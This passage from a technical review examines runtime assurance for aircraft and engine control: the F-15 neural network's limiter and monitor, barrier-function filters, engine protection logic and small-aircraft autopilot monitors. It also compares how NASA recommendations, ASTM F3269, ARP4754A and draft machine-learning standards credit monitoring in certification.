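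The simulated F-15 hardover had the same problem in pitch, with the envelope monitor acting at 6 g and the acceleration peaking at about 10.5 g. For any limit between those two figures, the aircraft was in S when the monitor acted but had already left R. If engineers had wanted to hold it to 7 g, for example, and the acceleration had still risen by 4.5 g after the trip, the monitor would have had to act at 2.5 g, too low for the team's 3 g and 4 g turns. (An earlier trip would probably have left a smaller rise, so 2.5 g is a pessimistic estimate.)

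A fixed acceleration limit cannot solve this well, because an aircraft can recover from 4 g in a steady turn but may not recover from 4 g when the acceleration is still rising in a hardover. A monitor could also use the rate at which acceleration is rising, but that measurement is noisier. NASA's floating limiter instead restricted the network's commands before the takeover, which increases G without speeding up the monitor.

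### Changing a command as little as possible

Another approach is to correct each command just enough to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers first choose a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. At each moment, a filter then finds the command u closest to the requested command u_c that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −a h

where a is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and the filter rarely interferes. As the aircraft gets closer, h may fall only more and more slowly, so the aircraft can approach the edge but not cross it. Control engineers call h a control barrier function.

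The rolling aircraft makes a convenient example. With no further control input, it coasts through another p/2 degrees, so a suitable choice for a roll to the right is

h = 90 − φ − p/2

where φ is the bank angle. Substituting the equation for the roll rate gives dh/dt = −u/2, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 2a(90 − φ − p/2)

Suppose a is 1 per second and the aircraft is banked 60 degrees and rolling at 20 degrees per second. The largest command allowed is then 40 deg/s², so the filter passes a request for 30 unchanged and reduces a request for 90 to 40. A matching rule applies when the aircraft banks the other way. Because the filter always allows a command of zero, it never requires more control than the aircraft has.

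The floating limiter did not account for the aircraft's motion, so it would have limited a sudden pitch command the same way whether the aircraft was flying level or already pulling 4 g. A barrier filter can restrict large commands only where they would be harmful, so in principle it gives the network more useful authority for the same protection.

However, the filter depends on a model of the aircraft. Suppose damage adds a constant rolling acceleration of 40 deg/s² that is missing from the model, and the autopilot keeps commanding more roll in the same direction. The filter would not fully oppose the disturbance until the bank angle had reached 110 degrees, 20 degrees past the limit. The floating limiter needed no such model and no motion sensors, which is an advantage on a damaged aircraft, where the model is most likely to be wrong. But the limiter's drift settings still depended on knowing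 the failure.

### Engine control

Jet engines have long used a simple filter of this kind. According to Schierman and colleagues, the engine's protection logic calculates the most fuel allowed by each limit on shaft speeds, pressure, temperature and acceleration. It then passes on the lowest of these values and the controller's requested fuel flow, but raises the result if the engine would otherwise get too little fuel to keep burning steadily. Since there is only one command to adjust, this is the smallest change that meets the calculated limits.

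NASA wanted to use a more advanced controller that estimates and controls thrust, which sensors cannot measure directly. *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms* (Wong, Schierman and colleagues, 2014) proposed monitoring this controller and reverting to a simpler, certified one if it behaved abnormally. In the later study, Schierman and colleagues kept the protection logic as the safety-critical part and added a separate monitor for poor performance. The fallback was a trusted controller that regulates the engine pressure ratio, a substitute for thrust.

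They tested the combination in simulation, with the throttle moving from idle to take-off power between 5 and 15 seconds. The advanced controller reached 90% of its final thrust at about 10 seconds and the trusted one at about 17. The advanced controller also briefly broke the limit on surge margin, which measures how close the compressor is to a breakdown of its airflow. This happened with no fault present and with the protection logic, an established filter, working.

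Schierman and colleagues then inserted three faults:

| Fault in the advanced controller | Protection logic | Performance monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden large increases in requested fuel | Stopped them, and the engine ran almost normally | Would miss the fault unless it checked the fuel requests |
| Steady fall in requested fuel from 15 s | Did not act, because no limit was broken | Switched at about 24 s, when the pressure ratio fell below 90% of its expected value |
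| Sluggish response during take-off | Did not act | Switched at 15 s, when the pressure ratio fell below what the trusted controller would have achieved |

Without the protection logic, the sudden increases would have caused an immediate compressor surge. Because the logic prevented the surge, a monitor that checked only the engine would not have detected the faulty controller. The F-15 handled a similar problem with a persistence counter, which made prolonged clipping grounds for reversion.

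The steady fall in fuel resembles the slow drifts that the floating limiter could miss. A monitor detected this one, but only after thrust had been falling for about nine seconds. A stricter trigger, such as 98%, would have tripped sooner but also caused more false alarms from sensor noise and weather changes. Both takeovers were smooth, which Schierman and colleagues attribute to running the trusted controller in the background, so it was already calculating suitable commands when it took over.

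They also retuned the limit on engine acceleration, which had been poorly tuned and made the protection logic too cautious. After 25 rounds of automatic adjustment, the measure of tracking error fell by about 45%. The structure of the logic stayed the same, so they expect no additional certification work. This result is useful for any capped controller, because a badly tuned cap can waste the benefit of a better controller.

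Schierman and colleagues conclude that engines suit runtime assurance because their limits are few, well defined and measurable, and that systems with more complicated definitions of safety will be harder to protect. The simulations give limited support to the first point, because the team chose both the faults and the checks that caught them, and assumed that all the hardware worked. They show that switching can restore performance once the right check is in place, but not how many unexpected faults a complete set of checks would miss.

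### Small-aircraft autopilots

The FAA and NASA studied small aircraft for a different reason. Hook and colleagues report that loss of control caused more than 40% of fatal accidents in general aviation, which covers most private flying. Even a simple autopilot could prevent many of these, but installing one on a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. They proposed pairing a cheap, uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor that would disconnect it and return control to the pilot. Most of the certification work would then move to the monitor, which would be simpler and could be standardised across aircraft.

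NASA tried the arrangement on a small drone by giving the drone's autopilot deliberately unreliable position data. When the reported position jumped too far between readings, the monitor switched control to a human pilot. The switch worked, but it happened several times in each flight, and at times it was unclear who was flying. The team had tried delaying the alert to the pilot and concluded that it should be prompt and hard to miss. In this design the pilot serves as the recovery function, and can use the aircraft's remaining controllability only after realising that the autopilot is no longer flying.

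Skoog and Hook also include a plan for tests on a Cessna R182. Its proposed limits were much narrower than the F-15's, with a bank angle of at most 30 degrees and a normal acceleration between 0.75 and 1.25 g. An autopilot for ordinary cruising and approaches does not need steep turns, so these limits would barely restrict it. The monitor would also warn the pilot when the aircraft was within eight seconds of exceeding a speed limit, and disconnect the autopilot at five seconds. This is a practical version of the switching condition, because the time remaining depends on both the speed and how fast it is changing.

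The plan had two stages. In the first, the monitor would only disconnect the autopilot. In the second, it would try to correct the autopilot's commands and disconnect the autopilot if that failed, which is close to the F-15's combination of capping and reversion. The planners warned that the second stage might not be worth the added cost and complexity.

Skoog and Hook call their findings a first step. They wanted a full model of pilots' reactions and much more flight and simulation data before certifiers judged the idea. Their report does not represent FAA policy. Hook and colleagues suggest adaptive autopilots as later candidates, because these might keep an aircraft controllable after a control surface fails and because nobody had managed to certify one. With the pilot as the recovery function, though, these autopilots would have the same problem as the F-15 network when reverting on a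 damaged aircraft.

### A combined flight and propulsion system

In a paper study funded by NASA and the FAA, Peterson and colleagues applied runtime assurance to an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, based on a reference design from Uber's air-taxi project, Elevate. The aircraft's propellers provide both lift and control, so a single system has to manage flight and propulsion together. The study compared the usual development process with one built around runtime assurance.

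In the runtime assurance version, the complex function was highly automated software, including automatic landing, with a low development assurance level. The recovery function was a less automated mode that left more of the work to the pilot. Both that mode and the monitor had a high development assurance level. The monitor would switch to the less automated mode before the aircraft violated a safety requirement. The team drew boundaries for hazards such as vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own wake and loses lift.

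Peterson and colleagues conclude that this arrangement has advantages for certifying complex systems and can give equivalent safety. They identify the monitor's safety boundaries as the key element, which agrees with the switching condition. But they compared the two processes largely by the development activities each required and the confidence those activities should give, and did not measure how often either aircraft would fail.

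The recovery function also relied on a highly trained pilot. The study assumed that air-taxi companies would begin with such pilots, improve the automation over several years, and later hire people with little training. Runtime assurance could support the first stage, but a minimally trained pilot might be unable to fly in the less automated mode. Before hiring such pilots, a company would need either a more capable recovery function or enough evidence to trust the automation itself.

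## What evidence do current recommendations and standards require?

Engineers broadly agree that a monitor, its switch and its recovery function need strong evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence a learned function still needs when it is monitored. NASA's 2023 recommendations keep the learned function's evidence requirements in place, ASTM wrote F3269 for functions that lack the usual evidence, and the guidance for civil aircraft systems allows less evidence under strict conditions. The newest documents on neural networks cover only networks that stop learning before flight, so they exclude the one on the F-15.

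### What NASA asks of each part

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, collected preliminary recommendations for civil aviation. They wrote them to inform the FAA and the committees that draft industry standards, so the recommendations bind nobody. These are the main ones for each part, with the F-15 for comparison:

| Part | What Brat and Pai recommend | The F-15 |
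|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It works in all foreseeable operating conditions, checks that its inputs are valid, acts in time, and survives whatever makes the complex function fail | The limiter ran on separate processors and needed no motion sensors, but let small or slow errors through |
| Recovery function | It is safe from any state in which the monitor may call on it, and survives whatever makes the complex function fail | The conventional control laws took over smoothly on an intact aircraft |
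| Switch | Changing between functions does not make the aircraft unstable | Switching off a healthy network caused little disturbance |
| Complex function | It keeps its own assurance obligations | NASA tested the network formally, but only for research flights |

A system like the F-15's would have the most trouble with the recovery function, because the same damage could make both the network and the conventional control laws fail. A developer could declare such damage unforeseeable, but the network is installed to handle it.

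Many of the other recommendations concern the monitor's specification. Engineers have to derive it from system requirements and safety analyses, have domain experts validate the assumptions, and trace each requirement to the code and back. Brat and Pai want the safety properties written in formal logic where possible. The F-15's persistence counter would suit this well, because "disengage the network if the pitch command stays at its bound for 0.10 seconds" has only one reasonable meaning. A rule to disengage the network if the aircraft handles badly would first need a definition of bad handling.

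Engineers also have to look for hazards that the monitor itself creates, such as disconnecting a network the pilot needs. Brat and Pai set no numerical limits on missed faults or nuisance reversions. They suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may be allowed more false alarms. This is sensible if the recovery function is safe, but not if the aircraft depends on the network. Another recommendation, that designers weigh the harm from a failed response against the benefit of a successful one, partly covers that case.

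Brat and Pai point to systems already in service. On some military aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System warns the pilot of an imminent impact and steers away if the pilot does not respond. Another technique compares redundant satellite measurements to find a faulty GPS signal. These systems are good evidence that runtime assurance can work, but each guards against a single well-defined hazard, and a monitor for a damaged aircraft would have to judge something much harder to define.

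### Does a monitor relieve the learned function?

ASTM F3269 lets a developer use runtime assurance with a function that has not gone through the traditional development process. Brat and Pai allow no such exemption, which they describe as a notable difference between their recommendations and the standard. They argue that the developer must show that the whole system is safe, and that a well-developed complex function gives extra protection against unforeseen interactions. The reliability formula given earlier supports their position, since even a good monitor cannot compensate for a network that issues bad commands often enough.

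The two positions are closer than they first appear. F3269 also says that designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function. Brat and Pai reply that engineers find out whether a function is poor by applying the usual assurance objectives. That is a fair point, although the number of takeovers is another measure. ASTM's 2017 edition treated repeated takeovers in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was performing improperly, but this measure is available only once the system is running.

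Brat and Pai require only that the monitor's development assurance level be no lower than the network's. A developer could therefore accept their principles and still argue for giving the network a lower level than the monitor, as long as the network met every obligation of that lower level.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the learned function and deals mainly with static (pre-trained) networks. The developer must show that the network does its intended job and does not contribute to a failure of the aircraft. The network should produce good outputs for inputs that were not in its training data and tolerate disturbed or unexpected ones. The data also need to be representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

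Developers would gather this evidence at every stage, from the requirements and the choice of algorithm to the finished system. They would test the network during training, after training and after converting it into the program that will run in flight. The last test matters because conversion can change the network's output slightly, as the F-15 team found when it moved its network from the design software to the research computer.

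This process needs a finished network to test, but the F-15's network was still changing during flight. Agogino and colleagues would let engineers use experience from service to retrain the network on the ground, then install the result as a new static network.

The recommendations improve the evidence for the network, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough for a given criticality, or how engineers should determine and adjust that criticality. They therefore leave open how much of that evidence a monitor could replace.

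### How architecture changes the assurance level

The usual guidance on this comes from SAE's ARP4754A, a 2010 guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems. Engineers first set a development assurance level for a whole function and then assign levels to the parts that perform it. The arrangement of those parts can justify a lower level for some of them. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examined what this would mean for neural networks. For a function whose failure could be catastrophic, the main arrangements are:

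| Arrangement | Possible levels | Difficulty with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Network at A | There is no agreed way to show that it meets Level A |
| Network and monitor | Monitor at A, network at C | The monitor can stop a bad output but has nothing to replace it with |
| Network and backup | Backup at A, network at C | The network has to detect its own failures |
| Network, monitor and backup | Monitor, switch and backup at A, network at C | The monitor has to recognise all the network's failures |

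The last row covers runtime assurance, where Fenn and colleagues consider Level C the lowest possible level for the network. This is stricter than the example based on DO-178B's section on safety monitoring, in which a network whose loss had only a minor effect could drop from Level A to Level D. A developer who had to satisfy both could not go below Level C.

Even the reduction to C depends on three conditions:

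- Engineers may take credit for the architecture only once.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Suppose an aircraft has two independent systems for steering along a runway, and engineers have already reduced one from Level A to Level C because the other is at Level A. Under the rule on taking credit once, they cannot then use a monitor inside the Level C system to reduce the network's level again.

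The requirement to detect every failure is the most demanding. The F-15's floating limiter alone would not meet it because it passed any sudden false pitch command of up to 52 deg/s². The envelope monitor might have caught the result, but NASA published no tests showing the two together caught every such error. Fenn and colleagues say it is unclear whether a developer could satisfy this requirement for a neural network, or even assure the network to Level C.

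They are more optimistic about protecting the monitor from the network's failures, which engineers can do by separating the two. The F-15 partly did this by running its limiter on different processors. But separate processors are not enough if the monitor depends on data that the network's software has already processed, because a mistake in that processing could corrupt the network's output and also hide the error from the monitor. Engineers would have to give the monitor its own data or develop the shared processing as rigorously as the monitor.

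To be worth having, a monitor must also be much easier to assure than the network. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this always holds. To recognise a wrong output, a monitor may need detailed information about how the right output follows from the inputs, and this may make it almost as hard to verify as the network. The floating limiter was easy to verify because it checked only the size and persistence of a command, but for the same reason it could not tell a helpful correction from a harmful one. Extending such a monitor to detect more kinds of error may at some point take more work than gathering better evidence about the network or restricting its operating conditions.

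### How a bounded system can still fail

A monitor can share the network's sensors or have its own, and each choice has a drawback. If they share sensors, a single fault can cause a bad command and also make it look reasonable to the monitor. Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor with a separate sensor that checks whether conditions suit the network, such as whether there is enough light for its camera. They also cite another research group's objection that the main system will surely have better sensors than the monitor. The monitor might then disconnect a network that has more accurate data than it does.

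A monitor can also enforce the wrong limit even if its code has no faults. Brat and Pai therefore ask engineers to verify that the conditions they assumed during design match those in service, for both the monitor and the recovery function. Fenn and colleagues point out that the monitor's most important setting may come from less rigorous work than its code. Engineers find out where a network performs poorly while developing it, perhaps to Level C, and a monitor whose code meets Level A then uses those findings to decide when to take over. The F-15 team set its limiter's drift rates in a similar way, by running the network in a simulator and adjusting the rates until the results were acceptable.

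Limits that change with the situation add another risk. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from self-driving cars that accepts a more uncertain estimate from a network when the situation seems less dangerous. They object that aircraft need margins for unforeseen conditions, and that the system may need the same kind of perception to judge the danger. The F-15's limiter had a comparable weakness, since it needed information about which failure had occurred before it could loosen its limits correctly.

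Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning, so engineers would have to verify a second learned function. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss a familiar-looking input that produced a wrong output.

In object detection, for example, some networks draw a box around each object they find in an image, and the box may be too small or slightly misplaced. Fenn and colleagues describe a program that enlarges each box enough to guarantee that it contains the object. But if the network misses an aircraft altogether, the program has no box to enlarge. The floating limiter had the same weakness, because it could reduce a correction but could not supply one that the network had failed to make.

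Repeated switching is a danger even when the monitor detects every fault. After the recovery function has returned the aircraft to a safe condition, the monitor may hand control back to a network that still has the same fault. The network then upsets the aircraft again, and each handover adds another disturbance. Brat and Pai ask for stable responses and for multiple monitors that do not conflict. They acknowledge that their recommendations do not yet deal fully with complicated switching rules, which could defeat both the monitor and the recovery function. A simple remedy is to keep the network disconnected after the recovery function first takes over, but a single false alarm on a damaged aircraft would then disconnect the network permanently.

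### A neural network at Level A

The most detailed recent example is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a safety argument for a hypothetical system that would steer an aircraft to keep it on the runway centreline after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues, who work for General Electric companies, assumed Level A to test their method on a difficult case. The FAA sponsored the research, but the report does not represent FAA policy.

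Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, send images to three neural networks. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The safety argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. There are three:

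- Intent: the specified behaviour is what the people who want the system actually need.
- Correctness: the system behaves as specified in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because engineers usually cannot match particular weights to particular requirements. Paul and colleagues instead ask developers to identify every way in which the network could contribute to a hazard. A requirement must then address each one, either in the network's own software or in the equipment that receives its output. A monitor or downstream check can therefore be a formal part of the argument. But they concede that it is hard to prove that developers have found every possible failure.

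Their hazard assessment classifies both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. To guard against these failures, an input filter rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three networks' estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

Each filter can prevent a wrong estimate by rejecting an image, but its network then produces no estimate. Unexpected glare or fog could lead all three filters to reject their images at once, leaving the aircraft without guidance. Losing guidance is also catastrophic, so the filters help only if something else can steer the aircraft.

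Comparing the networks would not reveal an error they all shared. Three networks similar to the one in the study would probably all do worse on night images, where that network's mean squared error was 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. This figure combines errors in position and angle, so it does not translate into a distance from the centreline. No published requirement obliges developers to train the networks differently.

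Shared errors can quickly outweigh the benefit of having three networks. Suppose each network has a probability q of being badly wrong during a landing. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3q² − 2q³

With q at 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. But if one error in 10 has a cause that affects all three networks, the probability is about 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times higher. The comparison is also more likely to miss shared errors, because networks that are wrong for the same reason may agree. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any set of similar networks.

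The wait of 10 cycles could also be too long. Paul and colleagues do not state how long a cycle lasts. At the rate of the training images, one per second, the wait would last 10 seconds. In that time, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second with its heading 2 degrees off would move about 10 metres sideways. A real system would presumably run much faster, but the 10 cycles must be consecutive, so a single cycle of agreement would presumably restart the count, as with the F-15's persistence counter.

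After the announcement, a pilot could take over. But Paul and colleagues also consider an aircraft with nobody to supervise or override the system, and the most serious gap in their design is that it has no conventional recovery function for that case. They chose redundancy as a simple example and note that other solutions exist, so the gap reflects unfinished work rather than a flaw in their method. Still, this Level A design lacks the kind of tested fallback that the F-15 had for an intact aircraft.

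They also leave open how to measure a network's probability of failure and how to detect its failures reliably in operation. Those are two of the three quantities in the reliability formula. Without them, a developer cannot calculate whether a monitored network meets a target for catastrophic failures.

### Where the authorities and standards bodies stand

SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning since they formed a committee in 2019. According to their presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and developers may not use it above Level C. A second issue should cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

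The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned another for March 2026. In August 2025 it aimed to publish in June 2026, but an undated EUROCAE web page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The limits described here come from the August 2025 draft, so the final text may differ.

The FAA takes a similarly gradual approach. In slides on its AI safety roadmap, the FAA (2024) distinguishes "learned AI", such as a pre-trained network, from "learning AI", such as a network that learns in flight. It also wants to use existing regulations as far as possible. The slides list runtime assurance as a research subject, not as an accepted method of certification.

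The FAA does not seem to have generally accepted ASTM F3269. Its *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024) accepts a set of ASTM standards for small aeroplanes, but these came from ASTM's committee on general aviation, while F3269 came from its committee on unmanned aircraft. According to the notice, novel designs, such as unmanned aeroplanes, may fall outside its scope. Their developers may have to propose their own methods to the FAA, which could include F3269. An FAA employee co-wrote a paper explaining the standard's revision with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, but that does not amount to acceptance by the agency.

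In Europe, EASA's mid-2024 guidance extended only to machine learning that works alongside people, so it would not have covered the version of the runway system that nobody could override.

The main positions on credit for monitoring are:

| Source | What a monitor allows | Does it cover a network that learns in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | The complex function may lack the usual development evidence | Yes, one of its examples is an adaptive neural controller |
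| Brat and Pai | The complex function keeps its assurance obligations | They do not exclude it |
| ARP4754A, as Fenn and colleagues apply it | The network may drop from Level A to Level C, under strict conditions | They do not exclude it, but the monitor must detect every failure |
| Paul and colleagues | A downstream check may deal with failures that the network's own requirements cannot | No |
| Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | The presentation does not define any credit, and the network's level may not exceed C | No |

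The clearest conflict is between ASTM F3269 and the recommendations of Brat and Pai. Under F3269, a monitor can make up for missing development evidence, but Brat and Pai treat it as an additional protection and would still require the developer to produce that evidence.

Developers might be able to use ARP4754A and the draft machine-learning standard together at Level C. They could build the monitor and recovery function to Level A, use that architecture to reduce a static network to Level C, and then follow the draft for the network. This would work only if the draft's limit applies after engineers take credit for the architecture. The presentation refers to the level of the item (the individual piece of software or hardware), which suggests that the limit applies after that credit. But it also refers to the outcome of the hazard assessment, which engineers carry out before taking the credit.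 If the limit applies at that earlier stage, a monitor could not bring a function with catastrophic failures within the draft's scope.
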